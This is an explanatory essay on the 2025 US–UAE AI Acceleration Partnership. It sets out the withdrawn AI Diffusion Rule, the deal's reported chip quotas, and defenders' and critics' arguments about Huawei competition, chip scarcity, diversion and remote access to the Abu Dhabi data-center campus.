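# The case made by defenders of the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership

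## Before May 2025: the export rule that was withdrawn and the agreement that followed

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is an agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates on artificial intelligence and the computing power behind it. The two governments announced it in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit. It opens the way for the UAE to buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips, and its first project is a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Defenders say the agreement will spread American technology through the Gulf and beyond, while critics say it puts a strategic asset in a country with close ties to China. To judge between them, readers need to know what US policy allowed before May 2025 and how much the agreement changed it.

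### Why the UAE needed permission

The chips at issue are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Developers link tens of thousands of them to train a large AI model and need more to run it for customers. NVIDIA, a Californian company, designs most of them. Because a cluster of GPUs is harder to copy than software, the US government has used the chips as its main means of influencing who can build advanced AI.

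The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, gave its reasons for the export rule in the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited a US intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

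BIS's controls on AI chips mainly target China. BIS has expanded them step by step since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, an October 2023 update cited China's use of such chips in trying to surpass the US military. The same update extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including the UAE. The worry about those countries was mostly diversion, meaning the physical movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

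The UAE was an awkward case because it hosts American forces and flies American aircraft but also does a great deal of business with China. Much of the doubt was about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, had worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and had held a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on its trade blacklist. G42 denied his allegations. It had already told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and in February it said that it had sold its investments in China.

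In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration had encouraged the deal. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Huawei equipment, and the two companies signed a security agreement they had worked out with both governments. That July, two Republican House committee chairs who were uneasy about G42's Chinese ties asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of them. The central bargain of the 2025 agreement, American technology in return for distance from China, was therefore about a year old when Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi, and a Democratic administration had helped to strike it.

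### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's final policy on AI chip exports was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The rule required a license for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. Licenses were easy to get, limited, or nearly impossible to get, depending on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters.

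The rule's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, as the top tier. Companies based and operating there could buy chips without a numerical limit, and mostly without applying for a license. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, where BIS would deny license applications by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the UAE, Israel, India, Poland and Switzerland.

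The rule set caps for middle-tier countries in units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing a cap by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

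| Route into a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | Any one buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |
| Country cap | All ordinary licensed buyers together | 790 million TPP for 2025–27 | About 50,000 |
| National authorization | One approved company, in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
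| Universal authorization | An approved company from a top-tier country | 7% of its own AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company |

The Biden White House's fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the same two main limits at 50,000 GPUs per country and 320,000 per approved national company. Once a country had used up its cap, BIS would refuse further ordinary licenses. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised to up to double, or around 100,000 H100s. The company allowance did not count against the country cap.

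The last row of the table mattered most to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. An approved hyperscaler could put up to 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, with no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American hyperscaler also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in the UAE.

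Under the rule, ordinary Emirati buyers could have shared 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, G42 could have applied for up to 320,000 more, and each approved hyperscaler could have added its 7 percent. Defenders of the 2025 agreement often describe the rule as shutting partners like the UAE out, which overstates how tight these limits were.

But those are ceilings, and the larger ones came with conditions that G42 in particular might have found hard to meet. National authorization required an arrangement between the two governments. The company had to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment and had no ties to the militaries or military-intelligence services that US export law restricts. It also had to give BIS a list of its customers, report its stock of chips twice a year, and explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country.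 (One method the rule suggests is timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.) These conditions would have formally tested the promises G42 had made around the Microsoft deal.

The rule also required approved companies to get separate permission from BIS before training the most powerful closed AI models, those whose developers keep the trained parameters private, in a middle-tier country. They could run finished models for customers without that permission. The UAE could have become a large provider of AI services under the rule, but it could not have counted on becoming a place where companies build frontier models. An Emirati official who wanted frontier models built there had reason to feel that Washington had limited the country's ambitions, however many chips the US was willing to sell.

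The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that BIS would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The complaint about status is fair on its own terms, since the rule did rank countries and did not place the UAE in the top tier.

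BIS promised a replacement. As Morrison Foerster notes, BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, and for the eighteen months in between, companies were unsure which parts still applied. Chips for the UAE still needed a license in May 2025 under the older controls, but there was no longer a published cap to indicate how many licenses BIS would grant.

### What the two governments agreed

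Two days after the withdrawal, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the public terms. The 10-square-mile campus would start with a 1-gigawatt data center and is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, which would make it the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42 would build it and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". The release presents the campus as a hub for the region within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, where nearly half of the world's people live and cloud services could reach them with little delay.

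The UAE committed to preventing diversion. The two governments would strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which require providers to verify who is renting their computers, and would reserve the computing power for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The release does not specify a number of chips, describe any inspections, or mention a limit on training frontier models in the UAE like the one the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed.

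On 28 May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave a little more detail in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He listed the companies working on the campus as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and said that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Emirati organizations receiving the chips would have to accept regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. The UAE would also invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

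Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. Neither government's announcement included that figure, which was later widely debated. About 80 percent of the chips would go to US companies building data centers in the UAE, and about 20 percent, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42.

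If the report was right, G42's quota could give it about twice the computing power of the AI Diffusion Rule's limit. The rule would have allowed G42, if approved, the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. The reported quota was 100,000 chips a year, or 300,000 over three years, however powerful each chip was. NVIDIA's best chips in 2025, the Blackwell generation, have more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 300,000 of them would equal nearly 700,000 H100s.

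The change was larger for the American companies, whose share would be 1.2 million chips over the three years. To place that many in one middle-tier country under the 7 percent limit, they would have needed a combined total of around 17 million chips of the same power worldwide, far more than they owned in May 2025. Because the limit was a percentage, the number of chips allowed would have risen as they built more elsewhere. But a 5-gigawatt campus in a single Gulf state is close to the kind of concentration the limit was meant to prevent.

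### The defenders

Three people did most of the public arguing for the agreement, and each had a stake in it.

David Sacks was the White House "AI czar", Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, when the two governments announced the deal. He is also a venture capitalist. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to him, points to his extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. He had left the czar's post by June 2026, when Moriarty (2026) reported on him for Fox Business in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI that September.

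Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, oversees BIS and its licenses. He still holds the office in December 2026 and is scheduled to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). In the department's May 2025 release, he praised the agreement for "extending the world's leading American tech stack to an important strategic partner". The "American tech stack", often called "the American AI stack", means US chips, data-center systems, cloud services, models and applications, sold abroad as a package.

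Jensen Huang has the plainest interest of the three, since he runs NVIDIA, which sells the chips. NVIDIA announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, and eleven days later announced that the board had reinstated him as chief executive. A committee of independent directors is still investigating after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

These three, and the officials and executives who sided with them, made three main claims. They said that Huawei would take the Gulf market if Washington refused to sell there, and that American operators and inspections would keep the chips under control even in the UAE. They also said the agreement would benefit the American economy, because the UAE would have to invest at least as much in AI infrastructure in the United States as in its own.

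## May 2025: the argument that refusing the Gulf would hand the market to Huawei

Critics in both parties attacked the agreement within days. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted safeguards before any deal with G42 went ahead, and eight Democratic senators asked the administration to reconsider. Sacks answered on X that the only question that mattered was "does China wish it had made these deals?" He thought it obviously did, and that Trump had made them first (The Hill, *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*, 2025). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is a partner in the campus, reposted the remark and called the agreement "extremely smart".

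Sacks gave a fuller version on television on 20 May. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road". The phrase refers to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed and built ports, railways and telecoms networks across much of the developing world. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

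1. The Gulf states have the money and the energy for large AI data centers, and they will build them with somebody's chips.
2. If the United States won't sell them chips, China will, mainly through Huawei.
3. Chinese systems will then spread from the Gulf to other countries.
4. The country whose technology the world uses wins the AI race.

The conclusion is that the United States should sell, with security conditions attached.

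This is a good argument against refusing outright. But the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the UAE buy a large number of chips, with limits and conditions, and the senators said they supported "sensible commerce" with the Gulf. To justify the 2025 terms, Sacks also needed to argue that the Gulf states would have turned to Huawei rather than accept a smaller or stricter American offer. His question about China's wishes doesn't support that claim, because China would presumably have liked to make almost any deal that brought the UAE closer, whether or not it had the chips to offer.

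### Why the number of customers might matter

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), recorded in Taiwan just after the Gulf trip, Huang explained why a chip seller's market share should matter to a country. He described AI chips as a computing platform. The more NVIDIA chips there are, the more developers write software for them. Better software makes the chips more useful, so NVIDIA sells more of them, which attracts more developers. The software is largely CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. On this view, an export limit not only blocks a sale but also slows this cycle and leaves room for a rival to start one. Huang said the AI Diffusion Rule would "exactly cause us to lose our lead".

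At Davos in January 2026, Sacks made the same point by comparing the UAE partnership to the alliances that helped Microsoft and Intel dominate desktop computing in the 1990s, Combs reports in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*. Windows' large user base attracted developers, whose programs attracted more users. Sacks also proposed judging who has won the AI race by whether the world is using Chinese technology or American chips and models in five years.

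It's useful that Sacks committed himself to a test, but the test combines chips and models, and the United States could win on chips while losing on models. A data center full of NVIDIA chips can run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as easily as one from OpenAI.

The comparison with Windows also overstates how tightly AI software is tied to one company's chips. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, notes that Google's own chips trained both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and that OpenAI has its own tool for programming GPUs. (Zvi, a critic of chip sales to China, discloses that he owns NVIDIA shares.) About 60 percent of NVIDIA's revenue comes from five hyperscalers, which are large enough to pay engineers to move their software to other chips. Smaller companies and universities can't do that, so the lock-in is probably stronger for them.

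The chip industry makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on lock-in. Flynn (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testified to the Senate Banking Committee for a trade association whose 80 members include chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs. He noted that about three-quarters of the American chip industry's 2023 sales were outside the United States, and that companies put much of that revenue back into research and factories at home. This is a reason to want foreign customers in general, but a weaker reason for any one sale while NVIDIA has more orders than it can fill, since another buyer would take the same chips.

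### Could Huawei have supplied the Gulf?

In 2025 Huawei almost certainly could not have supplied the Gulf at the scale of the American offer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The same administration was warning that Huawei would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, though the UAE alone was reportedly to get 500,000 American chips a year, which were more powerful than Huawei's.

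Even supporters of the agreement accepted that Huawei was short of chips. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the deals "extremely positive" for American AI companies, but also said that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell Ascend chips outside China.

The estimates for 2026 are no better for Huawei. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a former National Security Council official's testimony at the same Senate hearing, cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B300 chips, against about 6.89 million for the United States. G42's reported share of the Emirati quota, 100,000 chips a year, falls inside Huawei's range, so replacing that share alone might have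 taken most of Huawei's production. Replacing the full 500,000 would have taken three to eight times its output.

Feith adds that NVIDIA's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. So the UAE would have needed several Ascend chips for every NVIDIA chip it gave up, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

The defenders' best reply is that the deals would secure the Gulf for American hardware before China could gain any share there. Patel and colleagues argued this, and it is close to what Sacks meant by getting there first. Huawei's shortage may not last, and a country that has built its data centers, trained its engineers and signed its contracts around one supplier is slow to switch, so the agreement would help protect against a strong competitor later. This argument is reasonable, but it differs from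 the claim that China was ready to step in and is much less urgent. If Huawei was years from being able to equip the Gulf, Washington had time to hold out for stricter terms.

The US government also had a way to make Huawei less attractive. When BIS announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, though it soon softened this to a warning about the risk of a violation. The legal reasoning starts from how Huawei gets its chips. US export law covers many foreign-made chips whose makers used American technology, and it forbids people from knowingly dealing in goods obtained in breach of the rules. According to Patel and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the silicon in the Ascend chips for a shell company that was buying on Huawei's behalf.

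An Emirati company that turned to Huawei would therefore have risked American penalties as well as a long wait for inferior chips, which makes the switch Sacks predicted less likely. But the warning is most effective against customers who have American chips to lose. If Washington had refused to sell to the Gulf and had also threatened anyone there who bought Chinese chips, the Gulf states would have had almost no legal way to build at scale, and good reason to defy Washington. China threatened legal action over the guidance, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025).

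Huawei has since begun to look for customers abroad. In June 2026, it was only considering selling its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). A few weeks later, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) described plans for a South Korean launch at the end of the year. Huawei went further in Egypt, where it bid to export 2,008 Ascend chips and the State Department began assembling a rival offer from NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In September, Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite the American warning, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). On 30 November, Huawei began renting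 out clusters of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to customers outside China, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026).

This is the pattern Sacks predicted, but it came a year later and on a much smaller scale. The Egyptian bid is less than half a percent of the UAE's reported yearly quota, even before accounting for its weaker chips. Huawei plans to release a better chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, though The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that the company's chips still trail NVIDIA's best.

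The administration no longer applies the argument everywhere. In November 2026, BIS added a license requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for American-owned buyers, as Morrison Foerster explains. By Sacks's reasoning, that should push Malaysia towards the Huawei chips it was already considering, a risk officials evidently decided was worth taking.

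### Selling chips or holding them

Many critics think Sacks and Huang put too much weight on which company made the chips. They think the amount of computing power a country and its companies control matters much more, because it determines who can train the strongest models and who can run them for the most users. Zvi argues that as long as demand exceeds supply, each chip NVIDIA sells to China is one it doesn't sell to an American buyer.

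If this is the right measure, the UAE agreement looks different from a sale to China, because most of the chips would reportedly go to American companies operating in Abu Dhabi and would still count as American computing power. The drawback is that G42's share would not. This split also weakens Huang's argument for the UAE, because the American companies taking most of the chips already build on American technology, and a data center in Abu Dhabi brings few new developers to it.

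In their letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the eight senators objected that chips were scarce (Senate Democrats, 2025). NVIDIA's orders for its Blackwell chips would take until the end of 2025 to fill, and even OpenAI was struggling to get enough. The senators wrote that filling the Gulf orders would "likely require deprioritizing U.S. customers" and that start-ups would suffer most. They also feared that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had struck its own chip deals that week, would come to rival the United States in AI infrastructure.

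Patel and colleagues argued that the deals would instead increase the computing power available to American companies. The power grid was limiting the growth of data centers in the United States, while the Gulf had cheap energy and could build quickly. Gulf investors could also help pay for projects that had become too large for even the hyperscalers to fund alone, including projects in the United States.

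Who is right depends on whether chips or powered data centers are scarcer. If chip factories are already at their limit, Gulf money mostly redirects chips to Abu Dhabi that would otherwise go to places like Texas. If American companies have more chips than they can power, a data center with power in Abu Dhabi adds capacity. Both shortages existed in 2025, and the chip shortage has lasted. Huang agreed in April 2026 that GPUs were scarce, but said suppliers could clear any bottleneck within two or three years once they saw the demand, according to Zvi. In November, Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said new US limits on foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely would not hurt the company's overall revenue because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

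If Huang is right about the bottlenecks, the senators' objection is strongest in the first few years, before manufacturers can respond to the extra orders. But the campus can't power many chips in those years. Its first stage is 200 megawatts, which would give 500,000 chips 400 watts each, less than half of what one Blackwell chip draws. The deal therefore probably did hurt American buyers, but less than the headline quota suggests, at least at the start.

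Feith takes a position between the two camps. He wants American technology to dominate world markets, and he thinks there were some good reasons to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But unlike Huang, he distinguishes between selling to partners and selling to China, where American chips could help Chinese companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and then export those to other countries. Someone who agrees with Feith can accept the market-share argument for the Gulf and reject it for China.

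### The same argument applied to China

Huang's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that the Gulf deals and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule got the United States halfway to a sensible policy. Huang replied that staying out of China was about 90 percent of the problem, and agreed that the United States had "10% done".

His reasons follow from the developer loop. By his count, half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. If NVIDIA can't sell there, he argued, those researchers will build on Chinese chips, and their platform will spread abroad as countries everywhere adopt AI. In the same week of May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Semafor reported that he called the controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies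 "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up.

A ban on selling NVIDIA's best chips would cut its share in China even if Huawei's chips never improved, so the fall in market share doesn't by itself show that the controls are helping Huawei catch up. Huang needs to show that Huawei is closing the gap because of the controls, but the estimates Feith cites show the gap widening.

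All the same, the administration moved towards Huang's position. In July 2025, it reversed its April decision to block the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. In December, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications for H200 exports case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government collected a 25 percent tariff, and Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

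Then the Chinese government held the purchases back. Lutnick told senators in April that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but that Beijing had not let them buy any because it wanted investment to stay with domestic chipmakers (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

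NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November Kress said the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne reported that by then several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Meanwhile, Eric Xu, a Huawei executive, said that its Ascend chips now outsold NVIDIA's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews.

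Huang had argued that Chinese developers would stay on an American platform if Washington let them, but when Washington did, Beijing mostly said no. A defender can answer that the offer came too late, because China had learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Feith thinks China would have sought independence anyway, since it built up its own solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without facing comparable American controls. He also allows that some in Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, in which case the refusal was partly a bargaining position.

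The episode is less damaging to the case for the UAE deal, since the UAE has no chip industry to protect and has been eager to buy American chips. But it exposes a conflict between Huang's two aims. As long as Chinese companies can't freely import NVIDIA's chips, they need nearly everything Huawei makes, which leaves little for export. Even if four H200s count as only one B300, the chips held in Hong Kong equal about 150,000 B300s, close to the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. If Beijing had let them in, Huawei might have had many more Ascend chips to offer customers in the Gulf.

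## June 2025 to January 2026: the argument that American operators and inspections keep control

Keeping Huawei out of the Gulf would be worth much less if China ended up using the American chips there. Lutnick responded to that worry in the U.S. Department of Commerce's May release, saying that "American companies will operate the data centers". According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), he also wrote on X that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they used operators and cloud providers it had approved. His examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's AWS.

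At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 4 June 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he feared that the United States would come to depend on computing power in the Middle East. Lutnick replied with a general rule that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", and said the cloud service would have to be American too. "So we control it while it's over there," he said, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. In July, Alford (2025) and seven other House Republicans praised the framework Lutnick had described in his testimony and asked him to replace the AI Diffusion Rule quickly.

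### Who controls what in Abu Dhabi

Lutnick could mean several things by "control." Khazna, G42's data-center subsidiary, is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle will jointly operate the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, according to Converge Digest.

| Kind of control | Who holds it at the campus | What it allows them to do |
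|---|---|---|
| Owning the building | G42 | Decide who enters, and supply or cut the power |
| Running the machines | OpenAI and Oracle, for the first gigawatt | See what the chips are doing and lock users out |
| Choosing the customers | The operators, within rules set by the two governments | Accept or refuse anyone who wants to rent computing power |
| Cutting off supply | The US government | Stop new chips from arriving |

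Lutnick's condition covers who runs the machines and, in practice, who chooses most of the customers. This is a valuable safeguard because OpenAI and Oracle have to obey US export law wherever their machines are, and their engineers would notice if a hall full of chips went offline.

G42 would still control physical access and the electricity, and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If the two governments had a serious dispute, the American operators could lock the machines but probably couldn't bring them back to the United States. Washington's main threat would be to stop selling chips to the UAE. That should worry the UAE, which wants new chips every year, but it wouldn't affect the chips already in Abu Dhabi. BIS also weakened the threat in July 2026, when it let G42 receive chips without a license.

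CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that without effective oversight and lasting American leverage, the Gulf projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

### Counting the racks

The defenders argued that smuggling was unlikely mainly because the hardware was so large. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) quotes Huang as saying on 17 May that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". NVIDIA's newest product was a rack that held up to 72 GPUs and weighed nearly two tons, which he said nobody would put in a backpack. Sacks told an Amazon conference in June that these racks "don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). A month later he said that Washington only had to send an inspector, who could "count the racks" (Combs, *UAE and US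 working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same case on 30 July. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that tracking the chips was "physically just counting".

The license that BIS gave G42 in November 2025 shows how this would work. It covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, then NVIDIA's best AI chip, which would fill about 486 racks of 72 chips each. Sacks put the weight of a rack at 1,600 kilograms, so the order would weigh nearly 800 metric tons. An inspector who spent a minute on each rack would finish in about eight hours. If all 486 are there, nobody has removed a large part of the shipment, and even ten missing racks, or 720 chips, would be obvious.

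However, counting racks would not reveal whether chips had been removed from inside them, because the GPUs sit in trays of four that technicians can slide out for repair. Someone who replaced one tray in every rack with a dud would have 1,944 chips to sell, and the inspector would still count 486 racks. To catch that, the inspector would need to check serial numbers and run the machines. An honest operator would catch it sooner, because OpenAI would presumably notice that one chip in eighteen had stopped working. So Lutnick's condition protects better against theft than Sacks's inspector, at least where an American company runs the machines.

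Huang's argument about incentives is also better than his argument about weight. He said that customers watch themselves carefully because they want to keep buying. This fits the UAE well, because it has staked much of its economic future on a long series of chip deliveries and would risk all of them for a few thousand smuggled GPUs.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send AI servers to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. The company is not a defendant, and the charges remain allegations.

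The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. According to the department, a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went this way between late April and mid-May 2025, while Huang was saying there was no evidence of diversion.

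Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" copies of real servers to satisfy inspectors. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. The group also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases for data-center space, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

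If the allegations are true, smugglers can move whole servers by the hundred, and counting things that look like servers proves very little. The allegations also weaken the idea that an American company is itself a safeguard, since the alleged organizers included a senior executive of one.

The case is less alarming for Abu Dhabi than for Southeast Asia. The indictment lists B200, H100 and H200 chips, which companies usually install in eight-chip servers. These are far easier to move than a two-ton rack. The buyer was an obscure intermediary that stored its purchases in a rented warehouse. It would be much harder to substitute dummy servers in a data center that OpenAI was using.

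Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, focused on Huang in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They pointed out that Singapore was already investigating chip diversion when he spoke, and that Malaysia's GPU imports had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year. They wanted BIS to pause licenses for China and Southeast Asian intermediaries until it had checked the buyers in person. They did not ask it to pause licenses for the UAE. The week after the indictment, Sacks still called the claim that chips sold to the UAE would go to China "bogus", according to Combs in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

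### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent remote access to them, which means using them over a network from somewhere else. Every rack in Abu Dhabi could be in its place while its chips trained a model for a customer in Beijing.

Kratsios took this more seriously than smuggling. He acknowledged that Chinese companies sometimes use front companies to rent computing power. He proposed making data-center operators verify their customers and monitoring the size of training runs. Few customers pay for multibillion-dollar runs, so he thought the dangerous ones would be "pretty easy to flag". He was much less worried about small jobs, such as running a Chinese app for its users.

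But flagging a customer helps only if someone is then required to refuse them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips used remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These are the large training runs Kratsios wanted to catch, and they were legal. BIS could have restricted them through the conditions on its export licenses, but historically it had not.

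Congress tried to give BIS clearer powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reported, but the bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The Commerce Department was still drafting its own rule on remote access at the end of August, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). BIS issued a rule in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Until then, keeping Chinese customers off the Abu Dhabi chips depended mainly on individual license terms and the operators' own checks.

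The promise reserves the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers but does not specify who may rent their cloud services there.

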